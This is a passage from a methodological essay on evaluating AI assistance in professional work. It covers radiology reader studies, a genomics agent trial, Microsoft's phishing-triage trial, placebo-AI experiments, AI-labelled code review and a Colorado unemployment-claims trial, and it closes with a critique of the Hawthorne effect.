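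The recognition rates are only a rough guide for studies of AI tools. Readers in those studies usually wait weeks between readings, so they should remember less than Fink and colleagues' readers did. But Fink and colleagues showed a later X-ray of each repeated patient rather than the original image, which might have been easier to recognise. They also measured only conscious memory, and a reader might read a half-remembered scan faster without realising why.

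A washout period between readings doesn't balance the order of the conditions. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, all six radiologists read every case unaided, waited two weeks, and then read them all again with the AI. The wait would have dulled their memory of individual images, but any practice they had gained with the cases or the study's procedures benefited only the AI condition.

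In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists wrote reports on the same 50 chest X-rays twice over several days, once with an AI that suggested text as they typed. The study balanced the order but had no formal washout, so a radiologist working unaided could reuse a phrase the AI had suggested a few days earlier. Mean writing time fell from 114 seconds to 105 with the AI, or 7.8% (p = 0.08). One radiologist saved 27%, another saved 11%, and the third took 9% longer. These times run from the first keystroke to the last, so they exclude any time spent studying the image before typing.

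Pellegrini and colleagues report a larger time saving of 18% on "complex" reports, but this figure is unreliable because they sorted the reports by how long each had taken without the AI. A report that took unusually long, perhaps because something distracted the radiologist, will usually take less time when the same person writes it again, and an unusually quick one will tend to take longer. Sorting this way therefore produces a saving on slow reports and a loss on quick ones even if the AI does nothing. The quick group did take 13% longer with the AI. When Pellegrini and colleagues grouped the X-rays by their findings instead, the largest saving (about 23%) was on those with a single finding, which doesn't suggest that the AI helps most with complicated cases.

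### Readers who never met a case twice

Some cases are too memorable to show the same reader twice. A specialist who has spent an hour researching a patient's genetic variant will probably remember it much longer than a reader would remember a chest X-ray. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore gave every reader different cases in each condition. They compared ClinGeX, an AI agent they had built for interpreting genetic findings, with a general chatbot (DeepSeek) and with work without AI.

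The study covered three kinds of task, with 15 readers and 45 cases for each. Every reader did nine cases, three in each condition, with the conditions in random order. Three different readers worked on each case, one in each condition, so all three conditions covered the same 45 cases.

| Task | Correct without AI | Correct with DeepSeek | Correct with ClinGeX | Median minutes per case, without AI → with ClinGeX |
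|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing the evidence on a genetic variant | 10 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 23 of 45 | 60 → 15 |
| Interpreting genes in rare disease | 13 of 45 | 14 of 45 | 26 of 45 | 30 → 15 |
| Choosing the next step in cancer care | 14 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 15 → 11 |

ClinGeX roughly doubled the number of correct conclusions, an effect large enough to detect despite the extra noise. A smaller effect might not have been detectable. The design also provides very little information about any one reader, who could get only zero to three cases right in each condition. Some kinds of carryover are still possible, since a reader who has watched ClinGeX consult a useful database can use that database on the next case without ClinGeX.

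The times are much weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because Zheng and colleagues relied on the readers' own estimates. The readers fitted the nine cases around other work over two weeks, so the online platform's timestamps included breaks and unrelated tasks. After finishing, each reader estimated an average time per case for each condition, in the same questionnaire that asked how much they liked the two AI systems. A fall from 60 minutes to 15 is too large to dismiss, but a reader impressed by ClinGeX could easily have exaggerated it.

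### AI before or after a first judgment

Researchers can also get an unaided and an assisted judgment in one sitting by showing the AI's output after the reader has decided. This method is quick to run and imitates a workplace where the AI is used for a second opinion, but it makes time savings very hard to measure.

Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, had six radiologists read 375 chest X-rays without AI and then again with it in the same sitting. A month later, the radiologists repeated both readings with a different setting of the same AI. The second reading in a sitting took 41% less time than the first with one setting and 46% less with the other. Tomiyama and colleagues acknowledge that this probably reflects a second look at a familiar image. The time taken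 to reach a final decision also includes both readings, so a radiologist who spends 100 seconds on an X-ray without the AI and 59 seconds with it has spent 159 seconds in total.

Tomiyama and colleagues consider the comparison between the two AI settings more robust, because the readings with each setting were a month apart. One setting was tuned to miss fewer abnormalities and the other to raise fewer false alarms. In 1,416 readings of X-rays without lung opacities (abnormal patches such as nodules), the radiologists were correct 812 times with the setting tuned for fewer false alarms and 740 times with the other, a difference of 72. But in the unaided readings from the same sittings, they had been correct 837 and 776 times, a difference of 61. So most of the apparent advantage existed before the radiologists saw the AI's output.

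If readers can see their first answers, their second judgment isn't independent, even after a long gap. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of mammograms, radiology residents waited four weeks and then reassessed each breast while viewing the AI's output and their original scores. The study measured how people revise an earlier opinion, which may differ from how they would judge a new case with the AI.

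*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence on how seeing the AI's output first affects decisions. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the output. Nobody worked without AI throughout, so the study compares two ways of using the tool and does not measure its overall benefit.

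The AI showed a red flag next to any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Among the radiologists who saw the AI from the start, the share who reported a finding rose from 20% when the AI's rating was just below 60% to 48% when it was just above. Among those who judged first, it rose from 25% to 40%. This second group almost never changed their minds after seeing the AI, so their 15-point rise must mostly reflect real differences between the findings. The first group's rise was 13 points larger, which is a rough measure of *anchoring*, the influence of a suggestion seen before making up one's mind.

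Anchoring made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the findings that experts were least likely to dispute, radiologists who saw the AI's output first were correct 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who made their own judgment first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Anchoring was much weaker for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists checked those more carefully whatever the AI showed.

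Judging first did not seem to take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, including the time the second group spent on revisions. But the groups were made up of different people, whose individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80 seconds either way for the difference, so judging first could have added a minute per X-ray without the study detecting it.

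The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. In the aneurysm study, the readers looked at the AI's marks first. If the inexperienced readers had judged each scan before seeing the marks, they might have believed fewer of the false ones. But if they had been as reluctant to revise as the veterinary radiologists, they would also have kept missing most of the aneurysms that the AI helped them find.

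## Phishing triage when analysts do or do not know about the AI

The radiologists in these studies knew when they had AI help, and knowing this may have changed how they worked, apart from any effect of the information the AI provided. Some of these effects can be separated in a trial at Microsoft, where one group of security analysts did not know that an AI had sorted their queue.

Many companies ask employees to report emails that look like *phishing*, an attempt to trick the recipient into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Security analysts then decide whether each email is malicious, and most are not. Microsoft sells an AI agent that classifies these emails and writes a short explanation of each verdict. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the agent with 167 analysts from outside the company.

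### Three groups of analysts

Each analyst classified 25 emails from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of the 93 to be malicious, and their judgments served as the reference standard. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | What they saw of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | Those the agent flagged as malicious came first | Nothing |
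| Aware | 56 | Same as the blind group | Its verdicts, explanations and accuracy rates |

Bono needed separate groups because analysts who have been told about the AI cannot forget it. In a within-subject study, the aware condition would have to come after the other two, so Bono could not have counterbalanced the order. The blind condition could also interfere with the control condition, because an analyst who had just found several malicious emails at the top of one queue might expect to find them at the top of the next.

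### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

Bono's main measure is the number of malicious emails analysts correctly identify per minute of their time. By this measure, the aware group was 6.5 times as productive as the control group.

However, no analyst worked the way this figure describes. Aware analysts read all 25 emails, but Bono counted only their time and results on the emails the agent had flagged, as if they had never opened the others. This imitates the real product, which closes the reports it classifies as harmless so that analysts don't spend time on them. The calculation also assumes that about 12% of emails are malicious and that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case in the 93 emails.

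For either group, the measure is:

- (share of emails read that are malicious × share of those the analyst identifies) ÷ average minutes per email

In this calculation, about 12% of the emails that controls read are malicious, compared with 100% for aware analysts. Aware analysts therefore see about 8.5 times as many malicious emails per email read (1 ÷ 0.118), even if they are no faster or more accurate than controls. The gain per minute is smaller, mainly because aware analysts spent longer on a malicious email than controls spent on an average one. The advantage of skipping harmless emails shrinks as malicious ones become more common. If 30% of emails were malicious, it could be at most 3.3-fold per email read, and Bono estimates a 2.0- to 2.6-fold gain per minute.

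Bono did the same calculation for the blind group, who had the sorted queue but no verdicts or explanations. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to sorting and skipping, and 17% to seeing the AI's verdicts and explanations. If these are shares of the increase from 1 to 6.5, blind analysts were about 5.6 times as productive as controls, and aware analysts were 6.5 times as productive. Bono gives no confidence interval for the split. Sorting saves no time for an analyst who reads the whole queue, so the 83% depends on analysts leaving the cleared emails unread.

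The gain varies considerably with the assumptions. In this table, 80% accuracy means 80% of the emails the agent flags are malicious and it flags 80% of the malicious ones. The percentages in brackets are the shares from sorting and skipping.

| | Agent makes no mistakes | Agent is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% of emails malicious | 6.5-fold (83%) | 5.0-fold (78%) |
| 20% of emails malicious | 4.0-fold (87%) | 3.1-fold (83%) |

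The agent caught all 11 malicious emails, but with so few emails, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would catch in general is about 72% to 100%. In Microsoft's internal tests on larger samples, its accuracy was close to 80%, so the 5.0-fold gain is a better guide to ordinary use than the 6.5-fold gain. Bono's employer sells the agent. This commercial interest probably had little influence on the raw data, because survey software recorded every decision and time, but it could more easily have influenced which of these four results became the headline.

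The headline soon lost its unit as well. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, the announcement of the agent's general release, wrote that it had "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". This can't be true of the trial, where controls already found 79% of the malicious emails. Pinkston also repeated Bono's figure of a 77% improvement in accuracy, which is mostly the agent's accuracy, not the analysts'. Analysts who see only emails that are truly malicious cannot raise a false alarm. (Microsoft has since extended the agent to other kinds of security alert and renamed it.)

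### Time over the whole queue

Aware analysts who read every email were not clearly faster than controls. They averaged 50.5 seconds per email and controls averaged 56.9, a saving of 11% (p = 0.47). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the saving of very roughly −19% to 41%, so the AI could have slowed analysts down somewhat or sped them up a lot.

The published units are probably wrong. The same table gives aware analysts' averages as 2.8 seconds for malicious emails and 1.8 seconds for the others, which cannot combine to make 50.5. The figures fit if 2.8 and 1.8 are minutes per email and 50.5 is the minutes for the whole queue, since 5 × 2.8 + 20 × 1.8 = 50. The control group's figures fit in the same way. A units error would not affect the percentages.

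The wide interval shows how much precision is lost by comparing separate groups. If Bono used an ordinary t-test, the p-value implies that the standard deviation of analysts' times was more than 80% of the average. A trial with separate groups would then need about 800 analysts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11% time saving. If each analyst were measured in both conditions and the correlation between a person's two times were 0.7, the trial would need about 240 analysts in total, by the formula given earlier.

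Compared with controls, aware analysts spent 53% longer on malicious emails (p = 0.006) and 24% less time on the others (p = 0.13). Bono concludes that they used the AI's verdicts to concentrate on real threats, but the order of the queue could also explain the difference. Aware analysts saw four of their five malicious emails among the first five, while controls saw theirs throughout the queue. People are often slowest when a task is new, as Johnson and colleagues' participants were with security warnings. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, so its times could show which explanation is right, but Bono does not publish them.

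### Planted errors

Bono had to create AI mistakes to study how analysts respond to them, because Microsoft's agent had made none on these emails. Kim and colleagues could use real mistakes in their aneurysm study. To make a wrongly cleared email, Bono took a malicious one, changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 received the explanation from a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono checked that nothing in the explanation obviously contradicted the email.

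In every queue, the agent wrongly cleared one malicious email and wrongly flagged one harmless email as malicious. Bono told the analysts who knew about the AI that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its clearances were correct, which matched their queues exactly (4 of 5 and 19 of 20).

The table shows how often analysts' decisions matched the agent's. Control analysts never saw the agent's verdicts, so their figures show how often people reach the same answer unaided.

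| Agent's verdict | Controls matching it | Aware analysts matching it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 82% | 88% | 0.37 |
| Malicious, planted error | 48% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Not malicious, correct | 65% | 86% | 0.009 |
| Not malicious, planted error | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |

Analysts who knew about the AI missed 46% of the malicious emails that carried a false clearance, while controls missed 17%. Each analyst saw only one such email, so about 26 of the 56 aware analysts missed it, compared with about 9 of the 52 controls. The 29-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 46 points.

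When the AI wrongly labeled emails malicious, 54% of aware analysts accepted the verdict, but 48% of controls also thought those emails were malicious without any prompting from the AI. The control group is therefore essential for judging how much of the 54% reflects automation bias.

Planted errors may still differ from real ones. The agent had originally caught every malicious email that Bono used, so these were probably easier to recognise than the ones it would miss in practice. Analysts might therefore miss more than 46% of the malicious emails that the agent wrongly clears in practice. The explanations that accompany real errors might also be more or less persuasive than the borrowed ones.

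The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which planted errors had a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from a supposed AI, then 40 more, 12 of them wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The initial run of correct suggestions was meant to build trust, whereas Bono told analysts from the start how often the agent was wrong. This may partly explain the difference, although the tasks and participants were also very different.

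### Did the analysts rubber-stamp the verdicts?

Bono writes that analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious, and later says the same of its verdicts in general. The broader claim is partly true. Of the aware analysts, 54% caught the email that the agent had wrongly cleared, so at least that share overruled the agent at least once.

They did so even though copying the agent would have earned them more. Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for correctly clearing a harmless one. Based on the percentages in the table, the average control analyst scored about 29 points out of 40 and the average aware analyst about 33. An analyst who copied every verdict would have scored 35 and finished much sooner, which also counted towards pay.

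Analysts who knew about the AI relied heavily on the agent's clearances, right or wrong. Bono calls them "less diligent" about cleared emails. This may be unfair, since an analyst who knows that 95% of clearances are correct has good reason to want stronger evidence before overruling one. The trial can't distinguish sensible trust from careless reading, because both increase agreement with the agent.

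The evidence on malicious verdicts is too weak to support even the narrower claim with much confidence. Analysts who knew about the AI accepted false malicious verdicts 6 percentage points more often than controls did, but the confidence interval runs from about −13 to 25 points. The agent may have had no influence on these decisions, or nearly as much as it had on the cleared emails.

Bono argues that analysts should not be shown cleared emails at all, because they readily agree with the agent's clearances. Suppose the agent mistakenly clears 20 of 100 malicious emails. Analysts who read only the flagged emails would find about 70 (88% of 80). Those who read everything would find about 11 more (54% of 20). An employer might accept missing those 11 attacks to save time, since most cleared emails are harmless, but the loss is not negligible.

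In Bono's own comparison with controls, one question was whether the share of malicious emails found would stay within about 3 percentage points of the manual level. With an 80% accurate agent, and after adjusting for experience, the share was 4 points lower. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.50), but that does not show that analysts did equally well with and without the agent.

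Bono also excluded 13 analysts who scored below 40%, four from the control group, six from the blind group and three from the aware group. Their scores were worse than guessing would produce, so some may not have been trying. But accuracy is one of the outcomes, so excluding people for low accuracy can bias the comparison. An analyst who would have scored 35% unaided might have scored 60% with the agent's verdicts and stayed in the trial, so the exclusions may make the controls look slightly too good. Bono reports that the exclusions do not affect the overall conclusions.

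### What knowing about the AI can change

In most studies that compare analysts with and without an AI tool, participants know when they have the tool, as Bono's aware group did. What they know about it can affect their speed in several ways.

One way that knowing about the AI may affect analysts is through their expectations. An analyst who expects the AI to help may feel more confident and decide sooner, while one who expects mistakes may check everything twice. Expectations are often too high. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people overestimated how much time AI would save them, and it saved time only on difficult tasks. Such overestimates are also a reason to distrust workers' own reports of their speed.

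Participants may also want to please the researcher. If they guess that the researcher hopes to find a time saving, they may hurry with the AI or slow down without it. Participants who fear that the tool will replace people have a reason to do the opposite. Workers also care what their colleagues think. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an AI's recommendations improved workers' accuracy less when others could see how much the workers relied on them. Being observed can also change how people work, with or without AI.

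Analysts who know about the AI may also put in a different amount of effort, and timing them may not reveal it. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while the others believed that a robot had already inspected each board and could see its marks. The marks were correct for the first 240 pictures, but the researchers left five defects unmarked in the last 80. The two groups spent about the same time on each board and examined about the same area of it, but students with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

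Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept looking but stopped paying full attention. The published test statistic gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, so the evidence is modest. If they are right, though, a study could find identical times in both conditions and miss a real fall in effort. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier research that found the opposite effect, in which people worked harder to make up for an unreliable partner.

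Unblinding can therefore make an AI look faster or slower than it is, and correcting for it requires knowing which effect is larger. Evidence from medicine suggests that the bias is often modest. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies that compared trials with and without blinding. When blinded and unblinded assessors judged outcomes in the same trials, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by about 14%, measured as an odds ratio. When patients and doctors knew the treatment, the estimated exaggeration was 10%, but the confidence interval included no effect. These trials measured health, so they are only a rough guide to working speed.

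### Telling people about an AI that does not exist

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectation by telling people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. Any change in performance must then come from that belief, as with a placebo in a drug trial.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people two sets of 40 word puzzles in counterbalanced order. The researchers told participants that during one set an AI would read their stress levels through a webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them, but the puzzles were equally hard in both sets. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. They solved about 24 in both conditions, but afterwards still rated their performance higher with the AI.

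People who expected the most from the AI tended to improve the most with it (r = 0.28), which Kosch and colleagues treat as partial evidence that expectation affects performance. But practice could produce the same correlation. Participants estimated their score just before each set, so those who had the "AI" set second could have both expected and achieved higher scores because they had already solved 40 puzzles.

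Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, reported that people worked faster when they believed an AI was adjusting the pace of their task. Participants identified letters that flashed on a screen. They took an average of 604 milliseconds with the supposed AI and 611 without it, and were correct slightly more often with it (90.1% against 89.4%). The researchers had told half of them that the AI would make their performance worse, and these people also improved. Kloft and colleagues argue that participants therefore weren't just trying to please them.

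This is a reasonable argument, but the speed difference is doubtful. It is only 0.12 standard deviations across the 58 people in the analysis, and an ordinary paired test would give a p-value of about 0.37. Kloft and colleagues found stronger evidence because they analysed more than 22,000 reactions with a model that allowed for differences in people's general speed but not in their response to the AI. The effect also did not depend on whether people said afterwards that they had believed in the AI, which is odd if belief caused it. Practice had a larger and clearer effect, with average times falling from 619 milliseconds in the first condition to 596 in the second.

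In the most recent of these experiments, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In two of the three conditions, they told the students that AI was improving the mouse's movements. Students' expectations rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. A combined measure of speed and accuracy rose by only about 1%, which could easily be chance, and error rates did not differ significantly either. But many students described the fake AI as helpful, calling the mouse "smoother" or "faster", and none suspected a trick, even when the researchers asked them about deception.

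So a belief in AI help can clearly change how people rate their own performance, but there is little evidence that it makes them faster. This is somewhat reassuring for studies that time people with a clock. However, these tasks involved actions such as clicking on a target, which left people little choice about how thoroughly to work. A security analyst can stop reading an email after 30 seconds or carry on for five minutes. The imaginary AIs also gave people no verdicts to accept or doubt. Expectation could matter much more in casework, but these experiments cannot show whether it does.

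### A label on human-written code

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to professional work in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four short files of code while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictitious AI called CodeForgeAI. They used a crossover design and rotated the labels, so each passage appeared with a label for some reviewers and without one for others.

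Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, by about 5 seconds (33%) for one six-line passage and 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex one of 25 lines, but the increase was negligible for simple code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which Khojah and colleagues use as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. Most reviewers (20 of 32) said they had treated labelled and unlabelled code alike.

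The placebo experiments tested for the opposite effect. If reviewers spend longer on work because they think an AI produced it, an unblinded study will measure a smaller time saving than the AI's output alone would give. An employer may want to include that extra time in the estimate, because real reviewers will also know which code came from an AI. But the extra time may shrink as reviewers learn how far to trust the tool. Khojah and colleagues did not score how many of the planted faults reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved the reviews.

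To make the label realistic, Khojah and colleagues also included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, such as a request for a temperature conversion formula. Fourteen reviewers said they had used this instruction, either to understand the code or to check whether it did what its author wanted. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the code with the instruction rather than from suspicion of AI.

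Bono's trial has the same problem on a larger scale. Aware analysts knew an AI was involved, and they also had its verdict on every email, its reasons and its accuracy rates. An analyst could read that an email contained a fake DocuSign notice with a link to an unrelated website, and go straight to the link. That would save time even for someone with no expectations about AI. The 17% of the gain that separates the aware group from the blind group therefore includes the effect of better information as well as any effect of expectation.

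A fourth group could have separated the effect of analysts' belief about the AI from the effect of the information it gave them. Bono could have told some analysts that an AI had screened the queue, but given them the control group's randomly ordered emails with no verdicts. They would have had the same information about each email as the controls, so any difference in speed or accuracy would have come from their belief about the AI.

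## Unemployment claims in Colorado and the choice of baseline

Bono compared analysts who had an AI with a control group that did the same task at the same time. Many employers have no control group, so they compare results with the AI against their own past records, a *historical baseline*. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labor department to make both comparisons, and got different results from each.

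When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefits, an adjudicator decides whether they earned enough beforehand and whether they lost the job through no fault of their own. The employer can dispute the claim. If the two accounts conflict or leave something out, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both sides. For example, a worker who quit may mention safety concerns, and the adjudicator has to find out whether these meet the legal test. Getting answers can take weeks, depending on how quickly people reply. Many adjudicators keep their own lists of stock questions, which they paste in and edit.

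Magesh and colleagues built a tool to help write these questions. It uses two small versions of Llama 3, a language model whose weights Meta publishes, so the department could run it inside its own secure system. One model suggests topics from the claim, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses among them and can add instructions, and the other model drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit. The researchers trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced, after using a larger model to clean up the examples' wording.

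### The trial

Eight adjudicators wrote questions for 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. They worked in batches of ten claims, alternating between batches with and without the AI, and a random draw decided which came first. They did one batch a week for the first five weeks, then worked at their own pace. In the sequence of ten batches, those with the AI came on average only one place earlier or later than those without it, so practice could not distort the comparison much. An adjudicator could still remember a useful topic from a batch with the AI and raise it unaided in the next, which would make the two conditions look more alike.

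Four adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the AI and two without. One adjudicator was promoted partway through and didn't finish, which left 788 of the 800 drafts.

Nobody sent these questions to claimants or employers, because the department had already decided the claims. The trial therefore measured how long the questions took to write and how good they were, but not whether they led to more accurate determinations. There was no reference standard for a good set of questions, so six people from the department's quality team and senior management compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim and judged which would be better to send. They did not know who or what had written each one. Some pairs included the questionnaire the department had originally sent, or one the AI had written alone. The reviewers made 1,598 comparisons.

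### Better than the past, no better than unaided work

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only four thought it saved them time.

On average, drafting took 4 seconds less with the AI (p = 0.8). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 40 seconds either side of that estimate, so a saving of several minutes per claim is unlikely. Some quick claims became quicker, but on complex ones the adjudicators spent the time they had saved on editing. They sent the AI's draft unchanged 22% of the time, and discarded it and started again 1% of the time. Questionnaires were also slightly longer with the AI, at 4.3 questions rather than 3.8.

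The reviewers' judgments of quality depended heavily on what they were comparing.

| Comparison | Reviewers' preference | Comparisons | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with AI or unaided adjudicator | No clear difference | 750 | 0.37 |
| AI alone or historical questionnaire | AI 54%, historical 31% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Unaided adjudicator or historical questionnaire | Unaided 56%, historical 26% | 105 | 0.001 |
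| Adjudicator with AI or AI alone | Adjudicator with AI | 202 | < 0.001 |

The AI's drafts seem to have been better than the department's past work, but the evidence is weaker than Magesh and colleagues' phrase "significantly outperformed" suggests. With only 90 comparisons, a difference this large could fairly easily be chance. Part of the AI's advantage may also come from better writing, since the researchers had cleaned up the grammar in its training examples, while the original adjudicators often wrote in a hurry.

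The unaided adjudicators had an even larger lead over the historical questionnaires, and the evidence for it is much stronger, so beating the historical baseline did not require AI. Reviewers also preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the AI's in direct comparisons.

Suppose the department had simply introduced the tool and compared the new questionnaires with the old ones. It would probably have found a large improvement and credited the AI. But that improvement has two parts:

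- change from the past = effect of the AI + effect of everything else that changed

The unaided group shows how large the second part is. In Colorado it seems to account for nearly all of the improvement.

### Differences between adjudicators

Some people can benefit from AI even when the average effect is zero. Magesh and colleagues separated the adjudicators who said the AI "often" helped them find new topics from those who said it sometimes or rarely did. The first group asked 1.1 more questions per claim with the AI, and the reviewers strongly preferred its assisted drafts to unaided ones (p < 0.001). This group's unaided drafts were worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared with the AI.

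If this holds up, it matters for claimants, whose chances should not depend on which adjudicator handles their claim. But the group had only two people, so although the 96 comparisons behind the result provide a good deal of evidence about them, they provide very little about other adjudicators. The researchers also grouped people by answers they gave after using the tool, which partly selected people for whom it had worked.

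Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may especially help less experienced adjudicators. That is plausible, but they grouped people by their opinion of the tool rather than by experience. Testing the idea properly would take a trial that recruited both new and experienced adjudicators and compared them.

### Why unaided adjudicators beat the past

Reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators' work to that of the people who had originally handled the claims by about two to one, although both groups did the same task. There are at least four possible reasons.

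The eight adjudicators in the study may have been better than those who wrote the historical questionnaires. The department chose them for their interest and availability, with input from managers, and they were relatively experienced. The researchers also excluded any claim that one of the eight had originally handled. This was sensible, because an adjudicator might have remembered the case, but it means other people wrote all the historical questionnaires.

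The adjudicators in the trial may have had more time for each claim, since they did ten a week and had no queue. The original adjudicators had a backlog to clear. The drafting times come from the trial's software, so there are no matching times for the historical questionnaires.

The software may have helped too. It put the claimant's and employer's accounts on one screen, and adjudicators used it in both conditions.

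Finally, they knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. Unlike the expectation effects in the phishing trial, this can affect people whether or not they have the AI.

The trial can separate the effect of the AI from these four explanations, because all four applied equally to both conditions, but it can't separate the four from each other. One inexpensive check would be to have the reviewers score questionnaires that the same eight people wrote for real claims during the same weeks. If those were as good as their trial drafts, the likely reason is that the department picked good adjudicators. If they were worse, something about the trial must have improved the work, though it would still be unclear whether that was the extra time, the software or the observation.

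Whether to use the AI depends partly on the reason for the improvement. If the screen layout caused it, the department could adopt the layout without the AI. If having more time caused it, the AI might be useful during a backlog, when extra time isn't available. An invented example, with quality scored out of 100, shows how the trial could have missed such a benefit.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
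| Ordinary work | 60 | 70 |
| Work in the trial | 72 | 73 |

The department needs to know how much the AI improves ordinary work, which here is 10 points. The trial shows a gain of only 1 point, because its participants have plenty of time and already write good questions without the AI. Comparing the trial's AI-assisted work with ordinary past work would give a gain of 13 points.

Magesh and colleagues believe something like this happened, and expect the tool to improve quality in practice, especially when caseloads are high. They may be right, but the trial didn't test adjudicators using the tool under ordinary pressure, so its results would look the same whether ordinary work with the AI scored 70 or 61.

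### What remains of the Hawthorne effect

A *Hawthorne effect* is a change in behaviour caused by being studied, and Magesh and colleagues list it among their explanations. The name comes from the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, where researchers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927. According to the usual story, output rose after every change, even when the light got dimmer, because the workers were responding to the attention.

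In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2009) analysed the lighting data, which they found in two archives after scholars had believed for decades that it no longer existed. The researchers at Hawthorne had always changed the lights on a Sunday, when the factory was closed. Output jumped on the Monday after a change, but only because Saturday output was always very low. It jumped just as much on Mondays when the lights had stayed the same.

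Output also fell when the experiments stopped for the summer, but apparently because summer was a slow season. In the second year, it fell in all three workrooms, although the researchers had been changing the lights in only one of them.

Levitt and List found that output was 3–4% higher while experiments were under way than before they began, but this difference disappeared when they compared days within the same room and month. They also found that workers responded slightly more to changes in artificial light, which the experimenters controlled, than to changes in daylight. The original evidence therefore contains at most hints of an effect, far weaker than the one textbooks describe.

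*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 later studies designed to test the idea, nearly all in health. Twelve gave some statistically significant evidence that taking part in research changes behaviour, but the studies differed too much for the reviewers to say how large the effect is or when to expect it. The reviewers also suspect that researchers most often bring up the Hawthorne effect after the fact, to explain a disappointing result. That is a reason for caution about Colorado, where nobody measured the effect of being observed.

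The effect appears larger in weaker studies. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) combined 15 studies in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* and found that the odds of the measured behaviour were 1.41 times as high when people were being studied. The figure was 1.79 in the seven weaker studies and 1.04 in the eight stronger ones, a difference from 1 that could be due to chance.

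Berkhout and colleagues became interested in the Hawthorne effect after running a trial that resembles Colorado's. They tested whether posters and pamphlets in French waiting rooms persuaded more patients to have a flu vaccination. The posters made no difference, but vaccination rose by about 3% in both groups compared with the previous year, while it fell across the district. The campaign would have looked successful in a before-and-after study of only the waiting rooms with posters. Their definition of the Hawthorne effect includes differences between people who join a study and people who don't. Colorado's selected staff would be part of the effect by that definition, so naming the separate causes is clearer.

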